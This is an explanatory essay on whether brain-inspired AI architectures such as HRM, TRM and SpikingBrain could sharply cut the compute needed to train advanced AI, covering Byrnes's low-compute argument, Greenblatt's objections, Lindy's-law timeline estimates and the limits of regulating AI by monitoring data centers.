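λ_i is the variance along direction i. A state that varies equally in ten directions has a ratio of 10, and one that varies in a single direction has a ratio of 1. After training, HRM's slow module had a ratio of 90 and its fast module 30. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have a larger ratio than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. Before training, HRM's two modules hardly differed, so the network learned this division. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, and they didn't test whether HRM needs the division to solve puzzles.

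Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung tested the idea more directly by building a version without the biology. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network and keeps two things in memory, its current answer y and its scratch work z:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

TRM does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. HRM's training traces errors back through only the last two updates, while TRM's goes through all seven updates of the last repetition. Without that change, TRM's Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Giving the two jobs to separate networks, as HRM does, lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. Splitting the scratch work into several levels lowered it to 77.6%, and storing the answer and the scratch work together lowered it to 71.9%. A network evidently benefits from keeping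 its answer separate from its scratch work, but it doesn't need a hierarchy on these puzzles.

| System | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Large mazes | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, no loop | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
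| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

### Would general ability be just as cheap?

These networks use more compute than their size suggests, so a 7-million-parameter network beating a large language model at puzzles doesn't show that general intelligence would need little compute. Training TRM on ARC took about three days on four H100s, or roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That is 1/50,000 of what GPT-4 used and 200 times what LeWorldModel used.

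ARC Prize paid $148.50 to train HRM and run it on 100 hidden puzzles. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys about 10^20 FLOP, or 10^18 per puzzle. A language model with 100 billion parameters could write five million tokens with the compute used for one puzzle. Some of this compute goes to answering each puzzle many times in altered forms and taking a vote. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that a substantial part of TRM's score depends on this procedure.

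HRM also needs most of that compute again for new puzzles. Its training data includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers it must give. This is within the rules, but it means that HRM learns those particular puzzles more than it learns to solve puzzles in general. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a grid and an identification number but not the examples, so it must have learned during training which rule the number stands for. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training.

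Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that an earlier version took the examples as input, which worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles. They switched to identification numbers because these worked better with ARC's small number of examples. ARC Prize didn't repeat those experiments. If the researchers are right, a version trained on more data could attempt new puzzles without retraining, but it would lose some of the advantage of needing few examples.

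The outputs are narrow as well. Both networks give one fixed answer to each question, and *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), which puts a similar loop into a small language model, points out that the original HRM couldn't generate open-ended text. The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku can't solve any mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, which may be wrong. People also have less to check, because a network that reasons in its internal states leaves no written trail, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

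Making TRM bigger didn't help either. Doubling its layers, with fewer loops to keep the compute similar, cut Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorizes a small training set instead of learning the rule, but says no theory yet explains why looping helps so much. Without a measured trend, nobody can extrapolate from TRM to a system that does a scientist's job.

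Such a system would also need knowledge, which these puzzles barely require. TRM's 7 million weights take up 14 megabytes at 16 bits each, while the text of English Wikipedia takes up more than 20 gigabytes. A small network might be able to do the reasoning and look up facts in a database, but it would still need to know a good deal about language and the world to tell which facts matter. Neither HRM nor TRM had to learn any of that.

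### Scaling the loop to language

In May 2026 Sapient applied its design to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version from random weights on 40 billion unique tokens. The run took 46 hours on 16 H100s, used about 10^21 FLOP and cost $1,472. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, trained with about 160 times as much compute, scored 58.0% and 48.0%.

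Little of that saving comes from the brain-inspired architecture. The team also changed the training objective so that the model learns to predict only the answers to questions, not the questions. They also let each word of a question draw on the words after it as well as those before it. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time, with the same data and compute.

| Model | MMLU | MATH |
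|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| Transformer that predicts only answers | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| The same, with each question visible as a whole | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| HRM-Text | 60.7% | 56.2% |

With similar compute, the best ordinary transformer, which had 3 billion parameters, scored 56.7% on MMLU, nearly matching Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the hundredfold saving in compute therefore does not require a brain-inspired design. But a 0.6-billion-parameter HRM-Text slightly outscored the 1-billion-parameter transformer on MATH and several other tests with half the compute, which suggests that the architecture cuts the compute needed by slightly more than half.

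Much of the rest comes from the training data. HRM-Text learned entirely from questions and answers, and one of its main sources, a collection called FLAN, includes training questions from several of the benchmarks in the evaluation. The team searched for copied test questions and found that they might have slightly raised the score on one benchmark. Still, HRM-Text had the advantage of much more practice on the benchmarks' kinds of questions than a model trained on general web text gets.

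Language models also wrote some of the answers in HRM-Text's training data. One of the mathematics sources, OpenMathInstruct-2, consists of solutions by Llama 3.1 405B, which took 38,000 times as much compute to train as HRM-Text. HRM-Text starts from random weights, but producing its data depended on the compute used to train those models, so it is not a reset in the strict sense.

Sapient found better evidence for its two separate modules in language than in the puzzles. When the team gave both jobs to one shared network, as TRM does, training became unstable at 1 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion, the shared network needed twice the compute for similar scores. So ARC Prize's verdict on the hierarchy may not hold for language. But Wang and colleagues have not tested HRM-Text above 1 billion parameters, and they write that factual knowledge still depends on the size of the model and the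 breadth of its data. They propose pairing a compact reasoning network with a separate store of facts, but they have not built this yet.

### Dragon Hatchling and Monty

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model from the company Pathway that imitates the brain in more detail. It is a network of simulated neurons, and the connections between neurons strengthen when they fire together, which gives the model a short-term memory. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it performs about as well as a transformer modeled on OpenAI's GPT-2 with the same number of parameters and the same training data. Training compute is usually estimated from those two quantities, so the two models need roughly the same amount, and this design has not yet lowered the compute needed.

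The Thousand Brains Project departs much further from language models. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes the project's first system, Monty, named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Monty learns an object by moving a sensor over it and storing what it senses at each location. For a mug, it might store a curved handle on one side and a thin rim at the top. Learning changes only what Monty has stored for that location on that object, so learning about a bowl doesn't alter what it has stored about mugs, whereas most neural networks have more trouble learning new things without forgetting old ones.

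*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) compared how much arithmetic Monty and deep-learning systems need to recognize an object. Monty did well, and it needed much less arithmetic when it explored the object efficiently. This is a real advantage on a narrow task, and the developers call the work early-stage. No existing system, including Monty, is the complete brain-like learning algorithm that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects to need very little compute.

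### SpikingBrain

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences converted an already trained language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, into a design with a compressed memory and neurons that fire in spikes, both of which they compare to the brain.

In a transformer, each token's representation passes through three tables of weights, which produce a query q, a key k and a value v. Standard attention compares the query with the key of every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary S of fixed size instead:

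S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

o_t = q_t S_t

Here o_t is the output for token t. Both kinds of attention need queries, keys and values, so the new model can reuse the old model's three tables. The team also kept the weights of the feedforward layers, then trained the whole network further so it could adapt.

The spikes replace the numbers that pass between layers with small whole numbers:

spike count = round(x / threshold), where threshold = (average size of x) / k

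Suppose four of these numbers are 0.2, −0.6, 0.1 and 3.1. Their average size is 1, so with k = 2 the threshold is 0.5 and the counts are 0, −1, 0 and 6. A chip designed for spikes can skip the zeros and replace multiplications with additions. Ordinary GPUs gain little from this, because they run on a fixed clock whether or not a neuron fires.

The further training took about 150 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain scored 65.8% on MMLU, down from the original's 74.2%. A version expanded to 76 billion parameters, which kept some standard attention, scored 73.6%, compared with 75.3% for the original in the same test setup. Both SpikingBrain scores are from before the team added spikes.

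In return, the smaller model began answering a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times sooner than the original model. Most of the speedup came from linear attention. The team had to extrapolate the original model's time because they couldn't run it on a prompt that long. With spikes, about 69% of the signals were zero, which would save energy on suitable chips.

### Conversion as a general route

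The second version needed much less compute for the conversion. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B and replaced standard attention in every layer but the last. They used linear attention in some layers and standard attention restricted to selected blocks of the text in others. They chose the layers for restricted attention by replacing one layer at a time and measuring how much the model's scores fell.

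At first the converted model was almost useless. Its training loss started above 10, compared with about 12 for random guessing among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens. The team then trained it to match the original model's outputs and some of its internal signals. After 3 billion tokens it scored 69.9% on MMLU, or 96% of the original's 72.5%. HRM-Text scored 60.7% after 60 billion tokens, counting repeats. The old weights evidently still held most of the information in Qwen, and the new parts only needed training to use it.

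The converted model did not fully recover some of Qwen3-4B's abilities. On a test of finding information in long texts, it scored 50.9%, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-4B's base version. On a 2024 high-school mathematics competition, the converted reasoning model scored 33%, which rose to 47% after more training with a Qwen teacher. Qwen's own reasoning model scored 77%. Pan and colleagues attribute this gap to a shortage of equally hard problems in their training data. If so, more training would close the gap, but the new architecture may also be weaker at long chains of reasoning.

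Converting the language model took 4,656 A100-hours, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Pretraining Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 400 times as much. If that ratio held for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, converting it to a new architecture would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Nobody has published a conversion at that scale, but Pan and colleagues report that several companies now use the method on industrial models.

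Conversion works when the new design has parts that can use the old weights, and it works faster when more of the old design remains. For example, networks that keep some standard attention recover faster than purely linear ones. Some versions of Google's Hope were also converted from Llama. HRM could probably reuse a transformer's weights too, since its modules are transformer blocks. Monty stores maps of objects and has no parts that can use those weights, so its developers could use a language model only in other ways, such as to write code or label training data.

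## The claim that brain-like AI would need very little compute

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a brain-inspired network that could do a scientist's job would take little compute to train, though none built so far could do that job. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects human-level AI to start from random weights and need about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. That would be a reset in the strict sense. He also expects such an AI to be very hard to control, and he hopes researchers don't find the algorithm until they have a better plan for making it safe.

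### The cortex as an existence proof

The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which Byrnes considers the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes takes this uniformity as a sign that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language and everything else from experience.

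The next premise is that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. With only about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, the genome can hold rules for growing and adjusting connections but can't specify what each one should do. Byrnes adds that evolution had little time to change those rules after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that people have yet to discover.

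Byrnes's last premise is that language models don't have this core. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but not far beyond it. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to produce the same remark in the same context. He also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having a grammatical language to copy. In 2025 he wrote that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software developers added. One ability he said they lacked was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

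The point about the genome is hard to dispute, but it concerns only the length of the algorithm. A short program, such as Chollet's 10,000 lines of code, can take any amount of arithmetic to run, so Byrnes needs a separate argument for low compute.

### From the brain to a gaming GPU

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) builds on a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, on how many operations per second would be enough to do anything a human brain can do. Carlsmith was not looking for the minimum. The brain is the only known system that can do all these things, and a better design might need fewer operations.

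One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that reach synapses:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike a second and 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Byrnes prefers the lower synapse count and one operation per spike, partly because in one model of cortical neurons, synapses do little more than simple logic. His choices give at most 10^14 operations a second.

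Byrnes thinks even that estimate is too high, because it measures the compute needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced its hardware faithfully ran poorly on a PC a thousand times as fast, yet rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore divide the brain's figure by about 100 for an AI that ran the brain's algorithm in a form suited to chips, though he says he offers no justification for this factor.

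Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one such card could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The forecast was for about three years after researchers had learned how to build such an AI, which allows time for much improvement on the first version.

#### Memory

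The machine would also have to store what the AI knows. Byrnes guessed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model and that this knowledge compresses to about 10^10 bits, which would mean the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would give the same total. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read everything the AI knew 100 times a second.

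In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit for stored knowledge to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That is well over the 16 gigabytes of memory that the hardware post had assumed, but he kept his headline probabilities. The two figures may be compatible, because people need reminding of things they know. Most knowledge must therefore be inactive at any moment, and a computer could keep it in slower memory.

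Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes reports, thinks that training such an AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. A commenter on the hardware post points out a related problem, which is that the RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only when multiplying large matrices with few zeros, whereas brain activity is sparse. If each of 10^14 spikes a second required fetching even one byte from the card's memory, the card would be about 100 times too slow.

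These are good objections to simulating neurons. They matter less if researchers can rewrite the algorithm to suit GPUs, but nobody can say how well that would work because the algorithm hasn't been found. Even 1,000 GPUs would be only a hundredth of the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

### The compute in a human lifetime

A brain learns while it runs, so raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training a language model could take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Some people suggest that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years and stops early only because people die. Byrnes finds some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap.

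Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. The table shows this number multiplied by several estimates of how many operations a human-level mind performs each second. The widest range is from AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, and another row uses the early-2023 median from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Estimate | Operations per second | FLOP in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, after dividing by 100 | 10^12 | 6 × 10^20 |
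| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Carlsmith's spike-counting method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Metaculus, for human-level AI | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^26 |
| AI Impacts | 10^13.5 to 10^25 | 2 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^33 |

Every row except the top of AI Impacts' range is below the 10^27 FLOP used in the largest language-model run. But the estimates differ so much that comparisons with the brain alone can't show whether human-level AI would need a workstation or a large data center.

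In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the compute in a human lifetime, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $200,000. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, it would cost about $400,000, which is close enough for a rough estimate. Greenblatt expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years, in line with Epoch AI's trend for chip performance per dollar.

#### Checking Byrnes's thousandth

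Byrnes's comparison with 2022 refers to GPT-4, which he takes to have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that, 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is about as much as Meta used to train V-JEPA 2 and roughly a third of what a brain would use in 20 years at Byrnes's upper limit.

He also says that one gaming GPU could do the training, in perhaps "many months". Those two claims don't fit together well, because an RTX 4090 running at full speed would need more than seven years to do 2 × 10^22 operations. It could finish within months only if the total were much lower. A 20-year lifetime at 10^12 operations a second would take the card about three months at full speed, or seven at 40%. The single-GPU claim therefore depends on the factor of 100 that Byrnes did not justify.

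He actually expects researchers to use about ten H100s and go from random weights to an adult level in a couple of weeks. At 40% of peak speed, ten H100s would take about eight weeks to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost roughly $28,000. A university department could afford the training at any of these figures, so the inconsistency matters little for his broader argument. But that argument does depend on the brain's compute being near the low end of the published range, and he describes his own estimate as a guess based on opinions about what the brain computes.

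### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If pretraining a language model corresponds more to evolution than to childhood, the lifetime figures leave out most of the computation. One commenter asked Greenblatt why the compute needed should be close to that of one lifetime rather than nearer to that of evolution on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10^41 FLOP. The midpoint on that scale between her estimate and the lifetime figure of 3 × 10^23 FLOP is about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, or 200,000 times the largest training run so far.

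Greenblatt gave evolution some weight, but less than learning within a lifetime, because evolution is an inefficient way to search. The commenter replied that evolution also had far more data than anyone gets in one life. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's wiring plan and learning rates, but thinks a small team could find workable settings by trial and error.

The size of the genome supports Byrnes on this point. The genome holds 750 megabytes, while a language model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so children can't be inheriting anything like a pretrained model's store of knowledge. What they inherit could still have taken a lot of compute to find, because even a short program can take enormous compute to find if the search is poorly guided.

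Researchers can study finished brains, so they may not need to repeat evolution's search. Byrnes thinks that once somebody understands in outline the algorithm the brain uses, some 100,000 existing papers on the brain's details will quickly become useful. If the papers don't help, the extra compute would mostly go into experiments to find the algorithm, and the final training run could still be small.

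### Why nobody has found it

Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but Byrnes says none has led to a practically useful simulation, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom come from a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier, though he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

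His main comparison was with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which carried a $1 million prize. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, but that didn't mean the proof had to be extremely complicated. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the question. The comparison still holds, because a problem nobody had solved for 167 years turned out to be one that could be solved. But the example is awkward for him, because he had expected current kinds of AI to struggle to go beyond what people already knew.

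The history of compute makes the objection somewhat stronger. AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017, as much as Greenblatt estimates for a human lifetime, so a rich laboratory could have trained Byrnes's AI nine years ago if it had known how. But Greenblatt also argues that because compute has become cheaper, researchers can only now afford many experiments at this scale, so the chance of finding the algorithm should be rising. Even so, he would put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at only about 20% if progress in language models petered out. Byrnes expects the new algorithm in "probably 5 to 25 years".

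#### Rival architectures that only match the transformer

Another commenter pointed to Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM and other alternatives to the transformer, which perform about as well as it does. This suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The same commenter cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist, who has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If that is right, there may be no large reduction in compute left to discover.

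A reply in the same discussion was that the overall approach could be the bottleneck. These networks all learn by gradient descent to predict the same kind of text, so a different learning algorithm might avoid a limit that changing the architecture does not. Byrnes notes that the transformer and an older design, the LSTM, follow different curves of performance against compute, so the relationship isn't fixed. But the brain-inspired networks tested on language have shown little sign of a thousandfold reduction in compute. HRM-Text's architecture cut compute by slightly more than half, and Dragon Hatchling's hardly changed it.

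Someone who models the brain's deeper structures made a different criticism, arguing that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models mainly lack the parts beneath it that handle motivation and choice of action. If so, human-level AI would look like a language model with additions, and its builders would reuse the compute that went into pretraining. Byrnes disagrees. He says AI researchers already know the useful tricks from those deeper parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and that what they still lack is in the cortex. Neither side has an experiment that settles the question.

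### Whether the first version would be small

Greenblatt's strongest objection is that even if the algorithm exists and somebody finds part of it, early versions would be inefficient and developers would compensate with more compute. The first system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP by his figure, nearly a third of the compute used in the largest training run so far. He expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

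He also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with what they already have. They could add it to a language model, or train it to imitate 10^26 FLOP's worth of good human data. People don't learn that way, but they might do better if they could.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He argues that a person with a reflex to repeat what she has heard in similar situations would sound more knowledgeable, but the reflex would probably get in the way of her understanding. He expects a learner that mixed in this kind of imitation to be no better than a language model. Greenblatt answered that developers only need some way to benefit from the data, even if the brain's algorithm can't use it directly.

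Results from games support Greenblatt's view. AlphaGo Master learned from human games first and still became far stronger than any person, and AlphaStar did much worse without human games. Neither system used Byrnes's algorithm, so these results can't rule out that his would be different, but they show that a system can start by imitating people and then surpass them.

Byrnes uses Go as an analogy, saying that getting a program such as AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person is hard, but making it superhuman then takes very little extra research. Greenblatt agrees that AlphaGo Zero passed through the range of top players quickly, going from roughly the thousandth-best in the world to better than any human between the 15th and 40th hours of training. But he estimates that going from skilled to far superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much compute when a developer chooses the best network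 for each budget. A factor of 300 would turn a $28,000 training run into one costing more than $8 million, a significant difference for a small laboratory.

They also disagree about how much research would be needed. Byrnes expects it to take at most 30 person-years of work to get from the first results that anyone finds impressive to superintelligence. Greenblatt replies that developers needed years of work to get language models this far, even though a 30-page guide could describe the core of modern ones. In a note added to his post in July 2026, Byrnes says that the long series of improvements to language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share.

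Another commenter argued from evolution, which proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful. The brain might therefore contain, say, 20 separate innovations, and an AI with half of them might already be impressive while still needing a lot of compute. Someone replied that a person who copies a steam engine piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece is in place. The same could be true of AI, since evolution shows only that some order of assembly worked at every stage, and researchers may not find that order.

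Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. His estimate seems to fit the evidence better than Byrnes's confidence does, because almost every successful AI method so far first worked in an inefficient form. But even a version that needed 1,000 times as much compute as an efficient one would fit within the largest training run, so on both men's estimates compute is no longer the main obstacle.

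### Language models since 2025

If language models reach human level, developers won't have to wait for the brain's algorithm to be discovered. In 2025 Byrnes said we would find out "quite soon" how far language models could go, and some of the results are now available.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

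A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is not a stall. However, a freelance project comes with a client who describes the job, and it ends when the worker delivers. Running a company, which is Byrnes's own example, also requires finding customers and dealing with whatever happens for years, so these results don't show that AI can do it.

In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes had already changed how he put the claim. He said he should never have predicted a "plateau", because language models might keep improving in many ways, as chess engines do, and still never match people in others. He hadn't tried the new coding agents but believed the reports about them, and said their abilities would probably have surprised him if he'd had to guess beforehand.

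He attributed AI's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of similar published problems, which share a limited stock of techniques. That explanation was reasonable for the Olympiad, but it works much less well for the research mathematics of October and November 2026, when AI proved things that no mathematician had managed to prove. The models presumably still used many known techniques, as mathematicians do.

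The premise that survives is about accumulating knowledge. Byrnes imagines millions of people sealed off from outside help for thousands of years. They would invent language, science and an economy, as our ancestors did. He doesn't think millions of language models in a sealed box would do the same, because their new ideas would stay in the context and never enter the weights. A model might invent a mathematical concept, but it couldn't absorb that concept, work with it for months and then build the next one from it.

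In an online exchange, a reader suggested that developers could supply the missing step by running a million copies of one model for a week and training the next model on their best output. Byrnes replied that the copies would make mistakes, training would lock those mistakes in, and the models would get worse over many rounds. The reader thought experiments and human review could filter out the errors.

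The reader is probably right where a computer can check the work. AlphaProof trained on millions of its own proofs, and Lean rejected the wrong ones. In business or biology, a mistaken idea can survive for years before anything contradicts it, so Byrnes's worry is more serious there. A single proof or freelance project can't test whether the process keeps working over decades. His broad prediction that language models would stay close to existing human knowledge has done badly, but this narrower one hasn't been settled.

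### Rules that depend on watching data centers

An algorithm that needed little compute would matter to regulators even if language models reached human level first, because it would determine who else could build advanced AI. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is one five-hundredth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system. Ten H100s would be almost impossible to track, and individual gamers already owned many of the 130,000 RTX 4090s that Nvidia had sold by early 2023, so knowing where the giant data centers are would help regulators only a little.

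Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, so a limit at that level would cover many harmless academic projects, including V-JEPA 2. A determined group could also split the work between machines or not report it.

Controlling the idea instead of the hardware would also be difficult. Byrnes thinks that the important steps will come from researchers who publish experiments on toy models, and he considers regulating that work close to hopeless. He recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an encryption algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck down the restrictions. He also complains that campaigns for a pause in AI focus so heavily on language models that people working on replacements can present their research as the safe alternative.

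Monitoring would be much more useful if Greenblatt is right about the first version, because a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs a large data center. Regulators who monitored such sites could require tests before training began or before anyone used the resulting system. This protection would weaken as the algorithm improved, since a thirtyfold gain in efficiency would cut the same training to 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would have a limited period, perhaps little more than a year, when all the dangerous systems were in places they could inspect.

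Even high training costs offer limited protection. Byrnes argues in his hardware post that someone will eventually leak a trained system's weights, and that adapting the system for another purpose takes far less compute than training it. The only deliberate slowdown he finds plausible would require the leading group to keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for safety tests, and he expects that to gain months at best.

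## How a new approach would take over from language models

If language models fall short, the arrival of advanced AI depends on how soon someone finds a replacement and how fast developers can scale it up. Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that both steps could be quick. He was answering people who say that language models will never become AGI and conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. He made four claims, any of which could be wrong independently of the others: the successor would probably be a close relative of language models, it could well appear within a few years, enough chips for it would already be installed, and it would start from the level language models had reached.

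### How close a relative

Alexander argues that the successor would probably be closely related to language models. The brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent, so he concludes that AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning. On his family tree, the successor would then branch off at the transformer in 2017 or at the start of modern deep learning around 2010.

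This fits leading proposals such as V-JEPA 2, HRM and AlphaProof, which consist largely of transformers trained by gradient descent. It fits Monty and Chollet's symbolic descent poorly. The argument from the brain can't rule those two out, because the brain and GPT-6 Astra share little beyond having many simple units with adjustable connections. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes similarly objects to the idea that a successor would be "just" another kind of machine learning. Two machine learning algorithms can need very different amounts of compute.

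A new approach can share a language model's design without benefiting from the compute used to train one. V-JEPA 2, for example, has the same basic design as a language model, but none of its weights came from one.

### Nine years since the transformer

Alexander estimates when the successor will appear using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years will probably last about another n. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years, and he gives a 25% chance of one within three.

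The 25% follows from a single assumption, that we are living at a random moment in the transformer's reign. Call its age a and the total length of its reign T. The fraction of the reign that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor appears within t years if T is less than a + t, which is the same as a/T being greater than a/(a + t). Therefore

P(successor within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

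For a = 9 and t = 3, the formula gives 3/12, or 25%. The table applies it to other landmarks on Alexander's list, though he gives figures only for the transformer and deep learning.

| The next advance must match | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
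| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The choice of row makes a thirtyfold difference, and the formula doesn't determine which row is right. LeCun's proposal ranks with the transformer or below it in importance. Byrnes and Chollet want to replace gradient descent, which has been the standard way to train multi-layer networks since about 1986. For a method that is 40 years old, the formula gives a 25% chance of a replacement within 13 years and a 38% chance within 25. Byrnes expects his algorithm to be found in "probably 5 to 25 years", which is sooner than Lindy's law suggests.

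By comparison, the exact formula makes little difference over the next few years. If major advances arrived at a steady average rate with the same nine-year median, the chance of one would reach 25% after 3.7 years instead of three.

Alexander thinks the wait is probably shorter, because AI research is growing unusually fast. If advances depend on research effort rather than time, and effort grows 30% a year, researchers would put in a third as much effort over about the next 12 months as they have since 2017. The 25% chance would then apply to one year. That estimate is too high, because most of the effort goes into improving language models and the easiest ideas may be gone. Alexander says that in the past, growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

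The estimate gives the chance of an advance as important as the transformer, but such an advance might not lead to AGI. If only half would, the chance within three years drops to about 12%. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the possibility that the successor has already been published. Few people in 2017 knew how important the transformer would be, and the same may be true of a plan already in print, such as the one LeCun published in 2022.

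Lindy's law is therefore a poor way to pick a date. It is still an argument against being confident that a new approach is decades away, because anyone that confident needs a reason to put the successor in the bottom rows of the table.

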